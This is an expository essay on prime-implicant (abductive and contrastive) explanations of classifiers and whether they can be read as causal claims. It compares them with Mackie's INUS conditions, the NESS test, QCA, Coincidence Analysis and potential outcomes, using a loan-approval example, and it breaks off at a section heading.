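# Can rule-based explanations of classifiers be read as causal claims?

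## What is a prime-implicant explanation of a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values and returns a class. A bank might use one that takes an applicant's details and returns "accept" or "reject". A prime-implicant explanation of such a decision is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the class whatever the other values are, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. Researchers in formal explainable AI, who derive explanations by logical proof from the classifier itself, can now compute these sets for many kinds of model.

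Philosophers, lawyers and some social scientists have long described causes in similar terms, as necessary parts of a combination of conditions that together suffice for an effect. A prime-implicant explanation can therefore look like a statement of what caused the decision. Whether it is one depends on what the definitions guarantee.

### The loan classifier

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, describe a bank's classifier that accepts applicants only if they are employed and either are male or own property. Write E for employed, M for male and P for owning property, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The classifier is then the Boolean function

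f = E ∧ (M ∨ P).

Liu and Lorini's example applicant, Alice, is an employed woman who rents, and f rejects her. This section instead uses a man with a job and a house. He has all three features, f accepts him, and in a sense he qualifies in two ways.

A *literal* is a feature or its negation, and a *term* is a conjunction of literals. A term is an *implicant* of f if f returns 1 on every input that satisfies the term. An implicant is *prime* if removing any of its literals stops it from being an implicant. E ∧ M ∧ P is an implicant of f but not a prime one, since E ∧ M already guarantees acceptance. E ∧ M is prime, because having a job is not enough on its own (Alice has one and is rejected) and neither is being male (f rejects unemployed men). By the same reasoning, E ∧ P is prime. There are no other prime implicants of f. M ∧ P is not an implicant, because f rejects unemployed men even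 if they own houses. For rejections, the prime implicants are those of ¬f, which are ¬E and ¬M ∧ ¬P.

All of these terms describe the classifier as a whole, regardless of who applies. Liu and Lorini therefore treat being a prime implicant as a global property of the classifier, and count a prime implicant as an explanation of a decision only if it is true of the instance at hand. Both E ∧ M and E ∧ P are true of the man with the house, so both explain his acceptance. For an employed woman with a house, only E ∧ P explains the acceptance, although E ∧ M is still a prime implicant of the bank's classifier.

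### Abductive and contrastive explanations

The definitions in current use apply to any classifier, Boolean or not. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, state them for an instance v with class c. Let F be the set of all possible inputs and S a set of features. S is a weak abductive explanation if

∀x ∈ F [ (∀i ∈ S: xᵢ = vᵢ) → f(x) = c ].

In words, every input that agrees with v on the features in S gets the same class as v. An *abductive explanation* (AXp) is a weak one with no smaller weak one inside it. S is a weak contrastive explanation if

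∃x ∈ F [ (∀i ∉ S: xᵢ = vᵢ) ∧ f(x) ≠ c ].

A set S of features is a weak contrastive explanation if at least one input agrees with v, the input being explained, on every feature outside S and gets a different class. A *contrastive explanation* (CXp) is a weak contrastive explanation that contains no smaller one.

For the man with the job and the house, two inputs match his values for E and M, one with the house and one without. f accepts both, so {E, M} is a weak AXp. Neither {E} nor {M} is a weak AXp, as Alice and the unemployed man have shown, so {E, M} is an AXp. The other AXp is {E, P}. If he loses his job while M and P stay fixed, f rejects him, so {E} is a CXp. If only his sex changes, f still accepts him because he owns property, and if he loses only the property, f still accepts him because he is male. If both change, f rejects him, so {M, P} is the second CXp.

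Liu and Lorini say that a CXp rests on the familiar *ceteris paribus* clause, other things being equal, while an AXp rests on what they call *selectis paribus*, where only the selected things stay equal and everything else may vary, even all at once. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) and *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) both start from the same pair of definitions and match the AXp to the question "why this class?" and the CXp to the question "why not another?".

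The definition of a CXp allows its features to change without requiring it, but in a minimal CXp they all have to change. If the class could flip while one of them kept its value, the rest would form a smaller CXp. A Boolean feature has only one other value, so the applicant can read from {M, P} exactly which changes would have lost him the loan. With a many-valued feature such as income, a CXp guarantees only that some new value would change the class, and most new values might not.

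### How each family determines the other

A hitting set for a family of sets is a set that shares at least one element with every member of the family. It is minimal if removing any element would leave it with nothing in common with some member. The AXps of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa.

The man's case confirms it. To hit both {E} and {M, P} one must take E and then either M or P, which gives {E, M} and {E, P}. To hit both {E, M} and {E, P} one can take E alone, or else M and P together. The same holds for each of the eight possible applicants:

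| E | M | P | Class | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | accept | {E, M}, {E, P} | {E}, {M, P} |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | accept | {E, M} | {E}, {M} |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | accept | {E, P} | {E}, {P} |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject | {M, P} | {M}, {P} |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | reject | {E} | {E} |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject | {E} | {E} |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | reject | {E} | {E} |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject | {E}, {M, P} | {E, M}, {E, P} |

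A person with none of the three features is the opposite case from the man with all of them. Either lack is enough for a rejection, so no single change would get this person the loan.

To prove this in general, suppose an AXp and a CXp had no feature in common. By the definition of a CXp, some input of a different class agrees with v on every feature outside the CXp, and therefore on the whole AXp. But the AXp guarantees the original class for any such input, a contradiction. So every AXp hits every CXp. Conversely, suppose a set S is not even a weak AXp. Then some input agrees with v on S and has a different class, so the features outside S form a weak CXp. They contain a CXp, which S does not hit. The weak AXps are therefore the sets that hit every CXp, and the AXps are the minimal ones. An argument of the same form shows that the CXps are the minimal sets that hit every AXp.

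A feature occurs in some AXp exactly when it occurs in some CXp, which is important for causal readings. If a feature j is in an AXp, removing it leaves some CXp unhit, because the AXp is a *minimal* hitting set. That CXp must contain j. Swapping the two kinds of explanation proves the converse. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, calls such features relevant to the decision and calls a feature necessary if it occurs in every AXp. For the man with the house, all three features are relevant, but only E is necessary. Liu and Lorini's version of the example has a fourth feature, living in the city centre, which f ignores and which is irrelevant to every decision. Asking "why" and asking "why not" therefore identify the same relevant features but group them differently.

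### Computing an explanation by deletion

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find an AXp by throwing features out. One starts with all of the instance's feature values, which trivially guarantee the class, and takes the features one at a time. If the remaining values still guarantee the class without the feature, it goes for good; otherwise it stays. For the man with the job and the house, in the order E, M, P:

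1. Without E, the values of M and P remain. f rejects an unemployed man with a house, so E stays.
2. Without M, the values of E and P remain. f accepts every employed owner, so M goes.
3. Without P, only E remains. f rejects Alice, so P stays.

The result is {E, P}. If P had come before M in the order, the result would have been {E, M}. There is no logical reason to prefer either order, so whoever chooses the order determines which explanation the applicant hears.

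A single pass is enough because, as Marques-Silva points out, weak AXps are monotone, meaning that adding features to a weak AXp gives another weak AXp. So if E could not be removed while M was still in the set, it cannot be removed after M has been dropped. With n features the procedure needs n tests, while a naive search could check up to 2ⁿ subsets.

The tests can require a lot of computation. In each one, a solver takes the classifier, written as constraints, and searches for an input that agrees with the remaining values but gets a different class. If no such input exists, the remaining values still guarantee the class. The method therefore works for any model that one can express in a form the solver handles. Ignatiev and his co-authors apply it to neural networks by encoding them as mixed integer linear programs (linear constraints in which some variables must take whole-number values).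 In a 2023 survey, Marques-Silva reported efficient methods for decision trees and several other families of classifiers but still counted scalability as a problem for neural networks.

"Minimal" means only that nothing in the set is superfluous. A decision may have AXps of different sizes, and deletion can return any of them. Finding a smallest one is much harder, and in the worst case takes exponentially many solver calls. Ignatiev and colleagues do this with hitting sets. They guess a smallest candidate and use the solver to look for a counterexample. If there is one, the features it changes form a weak CXp, and the next candidate must include at least one of them.

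### From circuits to classifiers

Prime implicants come from the study of Boolean functions in the 1950s. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, in papers of 1952 and 1955, and the engineer Edward McCluskey, in 1956, wanted to find the shortest formula for a given truth table, since a shorter formula means a cheaper circuit. Their method merges rows that differ in a single place. In the loan table, f accepts 111, 110 and 101. Rows 111 and 110 differ only in P, so they merge into E ∧ M. Rows 111 and 101 differ only in M, so they merge into E ∧ P. A second step picks the fewest prime implicants that together cover all the accepted rows. Social scientists later adopted the same procedure to compare cases.

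In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) warn against omitting redundant prime implicants from explanations. For example, the function (X ∧ Y) ∨ (¬X ∧ Z) also has the prime implicant Y ∧ Z. A circuit designer can leave it out because the other two terms already cover every case. But when X, Y and Z are all true, X ∧ Y and Y ∧ Z are each sufficient for the result, so a list of reasons without Y ∧ Z is incomplete.

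Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, were the first to explain individual decisions in this way, under the name PI-explanations. Their classifiers compute a probability and compare it with a threshold. Shih et al. compile such a classifier into a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests that gives the same answer as the classifier on every input, and read the prime implicants from it. In their example, a university admits an applicant when the computed probability reaches 0.5. The features are work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having a good grade average. An applicant with all four has three PI-explanations. One consists of work experience and good grades, and the other two have three features each. An applicant with only work experience and good grades has a computed probability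 of 0.91, but the explanation would be the same at 0.51 because it doesn't include how far the probability is above the threshold.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva replaced the compilation, which can grow exponentially, with the solver queries described above. They called the resulting explanations abductive because abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. Darwiche and Hirth preferred "sufficient reason" and added the *complete reason*, the disjunction of all the sufficient reasons for a decision. *ExplAIner* (2026) still lists several of these names as synonyms for the AXp.

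The complete reason also shows the duality. For the man with the house, it is (E ∧ M) ∨ (E ∧ P), whose two disjuncts are his AXps. It can be rewritten as E ∧ (M ∨ P), whose two conjuncts, E and M ∨ P, are his CXps. Darwiche and Ji (2022) prove in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* that this holds in general, so they call CXps necessary reasons.

### Rules with and without exceptions

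An AXp can be read directly as an if-then rule. The rule "If the applicant is employed and owns property, accept" is true of f for every applicant who meets both conditions, including the man whose decision prompted it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since he would have got the loan even without the house.

Even a model made of rules can need a prime-implicant explanation. Marques-Silva gives a small decision tree in which the path leading to one decision tests all five features, although fixing two of them guarantees the same class. Someone who read the path as the explanation would cite three unnecessary features.

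Anchors, a widely used tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in 2018, also produces if-then rules, but it arrives at them by sampling. It varies the features outside the rule and checks how often the class stays the same. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a PI-explanation. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the general form: S is sufficient to degree δ if

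Pr( f(z) = f(v) | z agrees with v on S ) ≥ δ,

where one draws z from some distribution over inputs. At δ = 1 this is the weak AXp again, provided that every input has some chance of turning up.

When δ is below 1, the explanation depends on the choice of distribution. Suppose the bank draws its samples from past applicants, and 96 per cent of the employed ones are men or own property. With δ = 0.95, "if employed, accept" passes as a rule, even though it is wrong about every applicant like Alice and doesn't show that the classifier uses sex. If M and P are instead independent coin flips, the same rule holds only 75 per cent of the time and fails the test, though f has not changed.

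Marques-Silva reports how many rules from Anchors have exceptions. For boosted trees, which classify by adding up the votes of many small decision trees, a solver searched for any input that satisfied the rule but got another class. It found one for 3 per cent of the rules on a lending dataset and for between 80 and 99.7 per cent on the other four datasets, so most rules on those four did not guarantee the class. These figures count rules with at least one exception and do not measure how common the exceptions are. A rule that holds for 95 per cent of inputs fails this test just as a useless one does.

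Bassan and colleagues note the common complaint that the absolute guarantee leads to explanations too large to be informative. An example is a classifier studied by Shih and colleagues, which predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. One Republican's classification has 30 PI-explanations, and the shortest cite nine votes. Lowering δ can shorten an explanation, but it also breaks the monotonicity that deletion depends on, since fixing one more feature may lower the probability that the class stays the same. A set from which no single feature can be removed may then contain a much smaller set that still meets the threshold.

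Prime-implicant explanations are long partly because they must hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person could have. Marques-Silva concedes that later tests of Anchors that allowed for background knowledge gave less negative results on average.

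## What do social scientists mean by a cause?

Historians and political scientists often try to explain a single event, such as a revolution or the collapse of a state, and many describe its causes as necessary or sufficient conditions. *Causal concepts* (2013), a blog post on explanation in the social sciences, defines both terms as claims about what would have happened. A factor is necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it, and a combination of factors is sufficient if the outcome would occur given all of them.

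*cna* (Baumgartner and Ambühl), the guide to a software package for causal analysis, defines "sufficient" and "necessary" more weakly. A condition is sufficient if the outcome is present in every case where the condition is, and necessary if the condition is present in every case where the outcome is. Patterns like these need not be causal. Streets get wet whenever it rains, so in this sense a wet street is a necessary condition of rain, though it doesn't cause rain. The stronger definition is closer to what people mean by a cause, but a researcher with a table of cases can directly check only the weaker one.

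### Mackie's short circuit

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts from a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a working sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were sufficient together, and the last two would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie calls a factor like the short circuit an INUS condition: an Insufficient but Necessary part of a combination that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient.

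In symbols, let A be the short circuit, X the rest of its combination, Z the disjunction of all the other minimal sufficient combinations, and R the fire. A is an INUS condition of R if

R occurs exactly when (A ∧ X) ∨ Z holds,

and neither A nor X is sufficient for R by itself. The definition presupposes that some condition, however complicated, is both necessary and sufficient for the result. If houses sometimes burned for no sufficient reason at all, the fire would have no INUS conditions.

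The word "necessary" in the acronym is a little misleading, because Mackie only requires that A is not redundant in its combination, i.e. that X is not enough without A. Something else might have taken the place of the short circuit, just as owning property can replace being male in the loan example. An INUS condition may also belong to every sufficient combination, as having a job does in the bank's rule, and then it is necessary for the result itself. Mackie calls a factor *at least* an INUS condition if it is one or is something stronger, for example sufficient on its own or part of the only sufficient combination.

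A short circuit can be an INUS condition of house fires in general without having caused this one. When someone says that A caused R on a particular occasion, Mackie thinks that they usually claim four things:

1. A is at least an INUS condition of R.
2. A was present.
3. The other factors in its combination, X, were present too.
4. Every sufficient combination that does not contain A was absent.

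He supports this by looking at how the investigators work. They trace the course of the fire, establish that the short circuit happened in the right surroundings, and rule out other sources. Anyone who disputes their conclusion has to challenge one of these points, for instance by showing that a lit stove had also fallen over and would have set the house on fire anyway. Mackie claims only that the four requirements are an important part of what people mean by "caused".

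The fourth requirement allows more than one sufficient combination to be present, as long as each contains A. Mackie's example is a cricketer who keeps wicket and bats well. He is injured, so he cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute behind the wicket drops a vital catch. Either the missing batsman or the dropped catch was enough to lose the match. Two sufficient combinations were therefore present, but both include the injury, and Mackie is willing to say that it caused the defeat.

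The answer also depends on what one takes for granted. "What causes influenza?" may mean "What distinguishes people who catch it from people who don't?", and then the virus is part of the answer. If everyone being considered has been exposed to the virus, the answer must be some other difference between them. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the *causal field* of the question.

### The NESS test

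Courts usually ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. This test fails when lightning and an arsonist's match both set a forest alight and either would have been enough. The forest would still have burned if either one had been absent, so neither is a but-for cause. The match also fails Mackie's fourth requirement, because a sufficient condition that didn't include it was present.

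The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a different test, which Richard Wright later worked out in detail under the name NESS, for Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, states it as follows. An event A is a cause of B if there is a set S of events, A among them, such that

- every event in S actually occurred,
- S is sufficient for B, and
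- S without A is not sufficient for B.

For the forest fire, S can contain the arsonist's match alone or the lightning alone, so both are causes. Halpern considers the NESS test much in the spirit of Mackie's, since in both a cause is a non-redundant part of something sufficient. But the NESS test has no equivalent of Mackie's fourth requirement, so a factor can be a cause even if another sufficient set was also present.

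Halpern's main objection is that nobody has defined "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons a cup of tea, and Pamela drinks it and dies. It seems reasonable to count the poisoning and the drinking as a sufficient set. But some people might be immune to the poison, so perhaps the set should also include Pamela's lack of immunity. There might be an antidote, so perhaps it should include the fact that nobody gave her one, and it is hard to see where to stop. Wright says that the cause must belong to the complete conditions of a relevant causal law, but Halpern replies that Wright defines neither "causal law" nor "relevant". The objection is fair for the poisoned tea, where the laws are only partly known, but it is weaker where someone has written down the complete rule that produces the outcome.

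A smaller difficulty is deciding which events may go into the set. Wright discusses a case in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause the injury. The first discharge is sufficient alone, so it passes the test. The second seems to fail, because 13 units are not enough alone and are unnecessary once the other 15 are added. But if a discharge of 4 units by the first defendant counts as an event, the second discharge passes, because 4 and 13 units together are sufficient and 4 alone are not. Halpern thinks that whether the 4-unit discharge counts should depend on what the first defendant could do. If that defendant could only switch the flow on or off, he could not have discharged 4 units.

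### Five types of cause

Mahoney, Kimball and Koivu (2009), in *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences*, list five types of cause that historical explanations normally use. One type is the INUS cause. Three others are simpler: causes that are necessary but not sufficient, sufficient but not necessary, and both necessary and sufficient.

Barrington Moore's claim that there is no democracy without a bourgeoisie makes a strong urban middle class *necessary but not sufficient* for democracy. According to the theory of the democratic peace, democracies do not fight each other. Two states both being democracies is then *sufficient but not necessary* for peace between them, since many dictatorships have also been at peace with each other. Causes that are *both necessary and sufficient* are extremely hard to find in social science, as Imai (2015) notes in *The Ontological Development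 of Historical Institutionalist / Comparative Historical Analysis Approaches*. The closest thing to an example is a combination of causes. On one common reading of Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the old regimes of France, Russia and China had social revolutions because the state broke down and the peasants revolted, and among comparable states such revolutions happened only where both occurred.

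State collapse illustrates *INUS* causes. *Militarization, factionalism and political transitions* compares 15 collapses between 1960 and 2007 with fragile states that survived, and with other crises in the same countries that did not end in collapse. No single condition was necessary for collapse, but several combinations of conditions were sufficient. These conditions included militarized political actors, extremely low income per head and factionalist politics. If a combination has no redundant parts and no part is sufficient alone, each part is an INUS condition.

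Political scientists sometimes use the INUS label less strictly. Imai describes an account of Latin American politics in which the rise of labour movements began a period of change and the responses of the ruling oligarchs determined each country's direction. Both conditions are necessary for such a turning point and together they are sufficient, so the account classes them as INUS conditions. If the turning point can't happen any other way, Mackie would say only that they are *at least* INUS conditions.

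The remaining type, the *SUIN* cause, reverses the INUS pattern. It is a Sufficient but Unnecessary part of a factor that is Insufficient but Necessary for the outcome. Imai's example is authoritarian rule, which can take forms such as rigged elections or repression. If authoritarian rule is necessary for some outcome, electoral fraud may be one way of meeting that condition. The link is partly a matter of definition, since fraud is more a form of authoritarian rule than a cause of it. Skocpol's work suggests a more clearly causal example. Pressure from stronger foreign powers could be one of several ways to bring about the breakdown of the state, which was necessary but not sufficient for revolution.

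A factor can be INUS and SUIN at the same time, because the conditions in a rule can be grouped in different ways. The bank's rule, E ∧ (M ∨ P), is equivalent to (E ∧ M) ∨ (E ∧ P). M is INUS because it is a non-redundant part of E ∧ M, which is sufficient for the loan. It is also SUIN because it is one way of satisfying M ∨ P ("male or owner"), which is necessary for the loan.

The type of cause affects which what-if questions are worth asking. Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, conclude that counterfactuals about necessary and SUIN conditions are more useful than those about sufficient and INUS conditions. The reason is clear for a necessary condition, since the outcome cannot occur without it. If an INUS condition is removed, some other sufficient combination may still produce the outcome.

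### Qualitative Comparative Analysis

The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced Qualitative Comparative Analysis in *The Comparative Method* (1987) as a way to find such combinations in data on a modest number of cases. The method rests on three ideas about social causes. Causes work in combination, so a factor may have no effect, or even the opposite effect, when the other factors differ. Several routes often lead to the same outcome (equifinality). And the absence of the outcome needs its own explanation, not just the reverse of the explanation for its presence.

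Suppose that a researcher wants to know how the bank decides but has only a record of 100 past applicants (the numbers are invented). She groups them by their combination of employment (E), sex (M for male) and property (P):

| E | M | P | Applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
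| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

QCA treats each row as a possible kind of case and identifies the rows that occur with the outcome, here 111, 110 and 101. It then uses the Quine-McCluskey method, which merges these rows into E ∧ M and E ∧ P, as it did for the circuit designer. These two terms involve different features, so they do not merge further. Only E ∧ M covers row 110 and only E ∧ P covers row 101, so QCA keeps both.

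The result is (E ∧ M) ∨ (E ∧ P) ↔ accepted, usually written EM + EP. The researcher has recovered the bank's rule without seeing it. *Bridging Crisp-Set Qualitative Comparative Analysis and Association Rule Mining* (Dom Luís, Benítez and Bas, 2025) explains each merger: if a condition leads to the outcome both with and without another factor, that factor is irrelevant and the researcher can drop it.

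*Pseudo-counterfactual analysis* reports that the classical procedure runs out of memory at about 11 or 12 conditions, and documents a newer algorithm that can handle up to 30. It starts with the simplest expressions and works up to longer ones. With three yes-or-no features, there are 3³ − 1 = 26 expressions. An expression passes if it is true of some accepted applicants and no rejected ones. None of the six single conditions passes, and only E ∧ M and E ∧ P pass among the twelve pairs. Any longer expression that passes contains one of these two pairs.

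To explain the rejections, the researcher repeats the analysis on the other five rows and gets two conditions, ¬E and ¬M ∧ ¬P. No single feature is enough to get a loan, but lacking a job is enough to be rejected. When the table is complete, this second result follows logically from the first, but real tables have gaps, and then it may not.

A *logical remainder* is a combination for which no case exists. If no employed woman without property had ever applied, the row 100 would be empty. A researcher who assumed that the bank would have accepted such an applicant could merge all four rows with E = 1 and conclude that only employment matters. The explanation would then leave out sex and property because of an assumption about an unobserved case. QCA users disagree about when such assumptions are legitimate.

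### Consistency and coverage

Social data rarely sort themselves so neatly, so QCA measures how well a combination fits. Its *consistency* is the share of the cases with the combination that have the outcome. Its *coverage* is the share of the cases with the outcome that have the combination. Dom Luís and colleagues write them as

consistency = n(combination and outcome) / n(combination)

coverage = n(combination and outcome) / n(outcome).

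All 35 employed men in the table got the loan, so E ∧ M has a consistency of 1. Since there were 45 successful applicants, its coverage is 35/45, or 0.78. E ∧ P also has a consistency of 1, and its coverage is 30/45, or 0.67. The two coverages add up to more than 1 because 20 applicants satisfy both conditions. E alone has a coverage of 1, because every successful applicant had a job, but its consistency is only 45/60, or 0.75. Within the data, a condition is sufficient if its consistency is 1 and necessary if its coverage is 1.

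If the bank had turned down one of the employed men without property, the consistency of E ∧ M would fall to 34/35, or 0.97. Many researchers would still treat the combination as sufficient, because they accept anything above a threshold such as 0.8. Damonte (2021), in *Modeling configurational explanations*, is stricter when the aim is explanation, and takes a contradictory case as a sign that the combination may lack a component, here perhaps a clean credit record. She also points out that with yes-or-no data, consistency is the conditional probability of the outcome given the combination. Probabilistic explanations of classifiers keep the same kind of quantity above δ, but it is computed over a sampling distribution instead of the observed cases.

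### Coincidence Analysis

Baumgartner and Ambühl's package implements Coincidence Analysis (CNA), a newer method related to QCA. Baumgartner introduced CNA in the late 2000s, and it has become popular in public health. Like QCA, it looks for sufficient combinations, but while QCA explains one outcome at a time, CNA can describe a causal chain by returning several linked formulas, for example one for who gets a job and another for who, given a job, gets a loan.

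CNA also guarantees results without redundancies. It removes every redundant condition from a sufficient combination and every redundant combination from the disjunction, which leaves what some philosophers call a minimal theory. Baumgartner and Ambühl, who developed CNA, say that QCA cannot guarantee this and that CNA is better at finding all the models that fit the data equally well.

The procedure rests on a revised version of Mackie's theory, in which a cause has to make a difference in at least one context. Each condition in the final formula needs a pair of cases in which that condition alone accounts for the change in the outcome, while the rest of its combination is present and the alternative combinations are absent. In the loan data, an employed man without property and an employed woman without property form such a pair for M. One such pair shows that M is relevant, but showing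 that a factor is irrelevant would require ruling out such pairs in every context. A factor's absence from the formula therefore means only that these data contain no evidence that it is relevant.

Comparing the two applicants proves something about causes only if they do not also differ in some unmeasured respect that matters to the bank. Baumgartner and Ambühl therefore require unmeasured causes to stay constant across the cases, unless they act through the measured factors. They concede that real data often violate this requirement, and that the inference may then be wrong.

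### Potential outcomes

The main rival approach makes that worry its starting point. It goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s, and Damonte calls it the default choice for analysing causal relationships. Each unit i, say an applicant, has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1) if it receives some treatment and Yᵢ(0) if it does not. The effect on that unit is the difference Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit at the same time, so researchers usually estimate the average effect over a population,

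E[ Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) ].

For the bank, we can calculate average effects exactly because f gives the decision for any input. Owning property changes the decision only for employed women, who are 25 of the 100 applicants, so its average effect on acceptance is 0.25. Being male changes it only for the 30 applicants who have a job and no property, so its average effect is 0.30. Having a job changes it for the 75 applicants who are male or own property, so its average effect is 0.75.

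Someone who had only the records and compared owners with non-owners would find that the bank accepted 60 per cent of the owners and 30 per cent of the others, a gap of 0.30 instead of 0.25. The gap is too large because employed owners are more often men, who would have got the loan without the house. Random assignment removes such bias, since the treated and untreated groups then differ only by chance. Without it, researchers compare units with similar propensity scores, meaning similar probabilities of being treated given their measured features. This works only if the measured features include the ones that matter.

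This approach's strength is that it estimates the size of an effect and makes explicit the assumptions needed to believe the estimate. It doesn't require a complete list of the conditions that produce the outcome, or a deterministic world. Its supporters have accused QCA of lacking any comparable account. Damonte quotes Møller and Skaaning's complaint that set-theoretic methods do little to distinguish logical relationships from causal ones, and Munck's insistence that causation relates changes in the properties of things and is not a logical relation. She grants that pruning irrelevant conditions cannot establish causation by itself, but she thinks QCA can still test whether a proposed set of conditions is credible, provided that the same conditions account for both the presence and the absence of the outcome without contradictions.

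Baumgartner and Ambühl give a good example from psychology of a cause that averages miss. On one theory, people experience "flow", a state of complete absorption, exactly when their skills and the challenge before them are both high or both low. If the four combinations of skill and challenge are equally common, skill has no correlation with flow. Even a perfect experiment would show an average effect of zero, because high skill produces flow when the challenge is high and prevents it when the challenge is low. QCA and CNA would find both combinations that produce flow.

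A statistician can reply that one should estimate the effect of skill separately for each level of challenge. This works well for two or three factors. Baumgartner and Ambühl answer that the number of possible interactions soon becomes unmanageable, since four yes-or-no factors already allow 65,536 different Boolean functions and five allow 4.3 billion. Their own methods have the same problem and have to search these functions selectively.

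### Causes of effects and effects of causes

Part of the disagreement arises because the two camps usually ask different questions. Mahoney and Goertz contrast qualitative researchers, who start from an outcome and look for its causes, with quantitative researchers, who start from a possible cause and estimate its average effect. The first group thinks in terms of necessary and sufficient conditions, and the second in terms of probability and correlation. For Mahoney, someone analyzing a case wants to know whether a particular event was a cause of a particular outcome in that case. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* places this question within a wider effort to develop a theory of *token* or actual causality, which concerns one outcome in one case. Mackie's four requirements and the NESS test belong to that effort. QCA and CNA analyze whole sets of cases, so a researcher explaining a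 single case still has to check which of their combinations was present in it.

A regulator who suspects the bank of discriminating against women wants to know the effect of a cause. The figure of 0.30 is a good start, but it depends on who applies. If every applicant owned a house, the figure would be zero even under the same rule, and a researcher who used QCA on those applicants could not have found E ∧ M either.

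A rejected applicant wants to know the causes of an effect, the rejection. Alice has a job but neither of the other two features, and she would certainly have got the loan as a man, so the 0.30 does not answer her question. The man with the job and the house would have got the loan as a woman too, so the individual effect of being male is zero for him, even though E ∧ M is true of him and sufficient for his acceptance.

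## How can these notions of cause be defined over classifier explanations?

Social scientists and researchers in formal explainable AI compute the same Boolean objects, but no published paper seems to translate the social scientists' causal vocabulary into classifier explanations. Gorji and Rubin (2021) come closest, with one remark in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*. In a list of earlier uses of prime implicants, such as circuit design and the study of gene networks, they mention that in the social sciences prime implicants are minimal combinations of causal conditions. They cite a review of QCA software but do not develop the idea. The translation below therefore combines published definitions from logic, philosophy and law, with short proofs where two of them are equivalent.

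### What a causal argument needs

An AXp lets its reader deduce the classifier's decision. The man has a job and owns property, f accepts everyone who has a job and owns property, so f accepts him. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that scientific explanations have this form, in which the fact to be explained is deduced from laws and particular conditions. But according to *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), Hempel regarded causal explanations as only a special case, and Wesley Salmon later required explanations to cite things statistically relevant to the outcome and urged scientists to take causal relations seriously again.

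The bank's rule f shows three ways a valid deduction can fail to identify a cause. "f accepts everyone with a job, and the man has a job, so f accepts him" is valid, but its first premise is false, since f rejects Alice, who has a job. "f accepts every employed owner who lives in the city centre, and he is one, so f accepts him" has true premises, but his address is irrelevant because f does not depend on it. Finally, if f accepts a woman, and f accepts women only if they own property, then she owns property. Both premises are true and relevant, but the bank's decision did not cause her to own property, since she would still own it if the bank had rejected her.

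A causal argument therefore needs true premises, no idle premise, and support for claims about what would have happened otherwise. A theorem by Liu and Lorini makes it easy to check an AXp against these requirements. Let λ be a conjunction of feature values and S the set of features in it. Write t(c) for "the class is c", [S]φ for "φ holds for every input that agrees with the instance on S", and ⟨S⟩φ for "φ holds for at least one such input". Then λ is an AXp for class c exactly when

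λ ∧ [S] t(c) ∧ ⋀_{p ∈ S} ⟨S ∖ {p}⟩ ¬t(c).

The first two parts are the premises of the deduction: λ is true of the instance, and every input that satisfies λ has class c. An AXp meets the requirement of true premises because both hold by definition. The first premise fails for a prime implicant that is false of the applicant, and the second fails for a rule with exceptions. These premises are about the input rather than the person. If the man made up the house on his application form, the true premise is that the form lists a house.

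The last part of the formula rules out idle premises, since λ would no longer guarantee the class if it lost any one of its features. Darwiche and Hirth mention that approximate explanations can be "optimistic", meaning a strict subset of a sufficient reason, or "pessimistic", meaning a strict superset. An optimistic explanation has a false general premise, and a pessimistic one has an idle premise.

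*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) justifies the minimality clause by noting that without it the full list of features would always count as an explanation. That is correct, but the same passage also describes the remaining features as the ones "the model actually relies on", which is too strong for the man's house. A feature can be needed in one explanation of an outcome even though the outcome doesn't depend on it. P is needed in {E, P} because E alone does not guarantee acceptance; Alice has a job and is rejected. But Alice differs from the man in sex as well as in property, and f would still have accepted him if he had lacked only the house.

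### Do explanations support claims about what would have happened?

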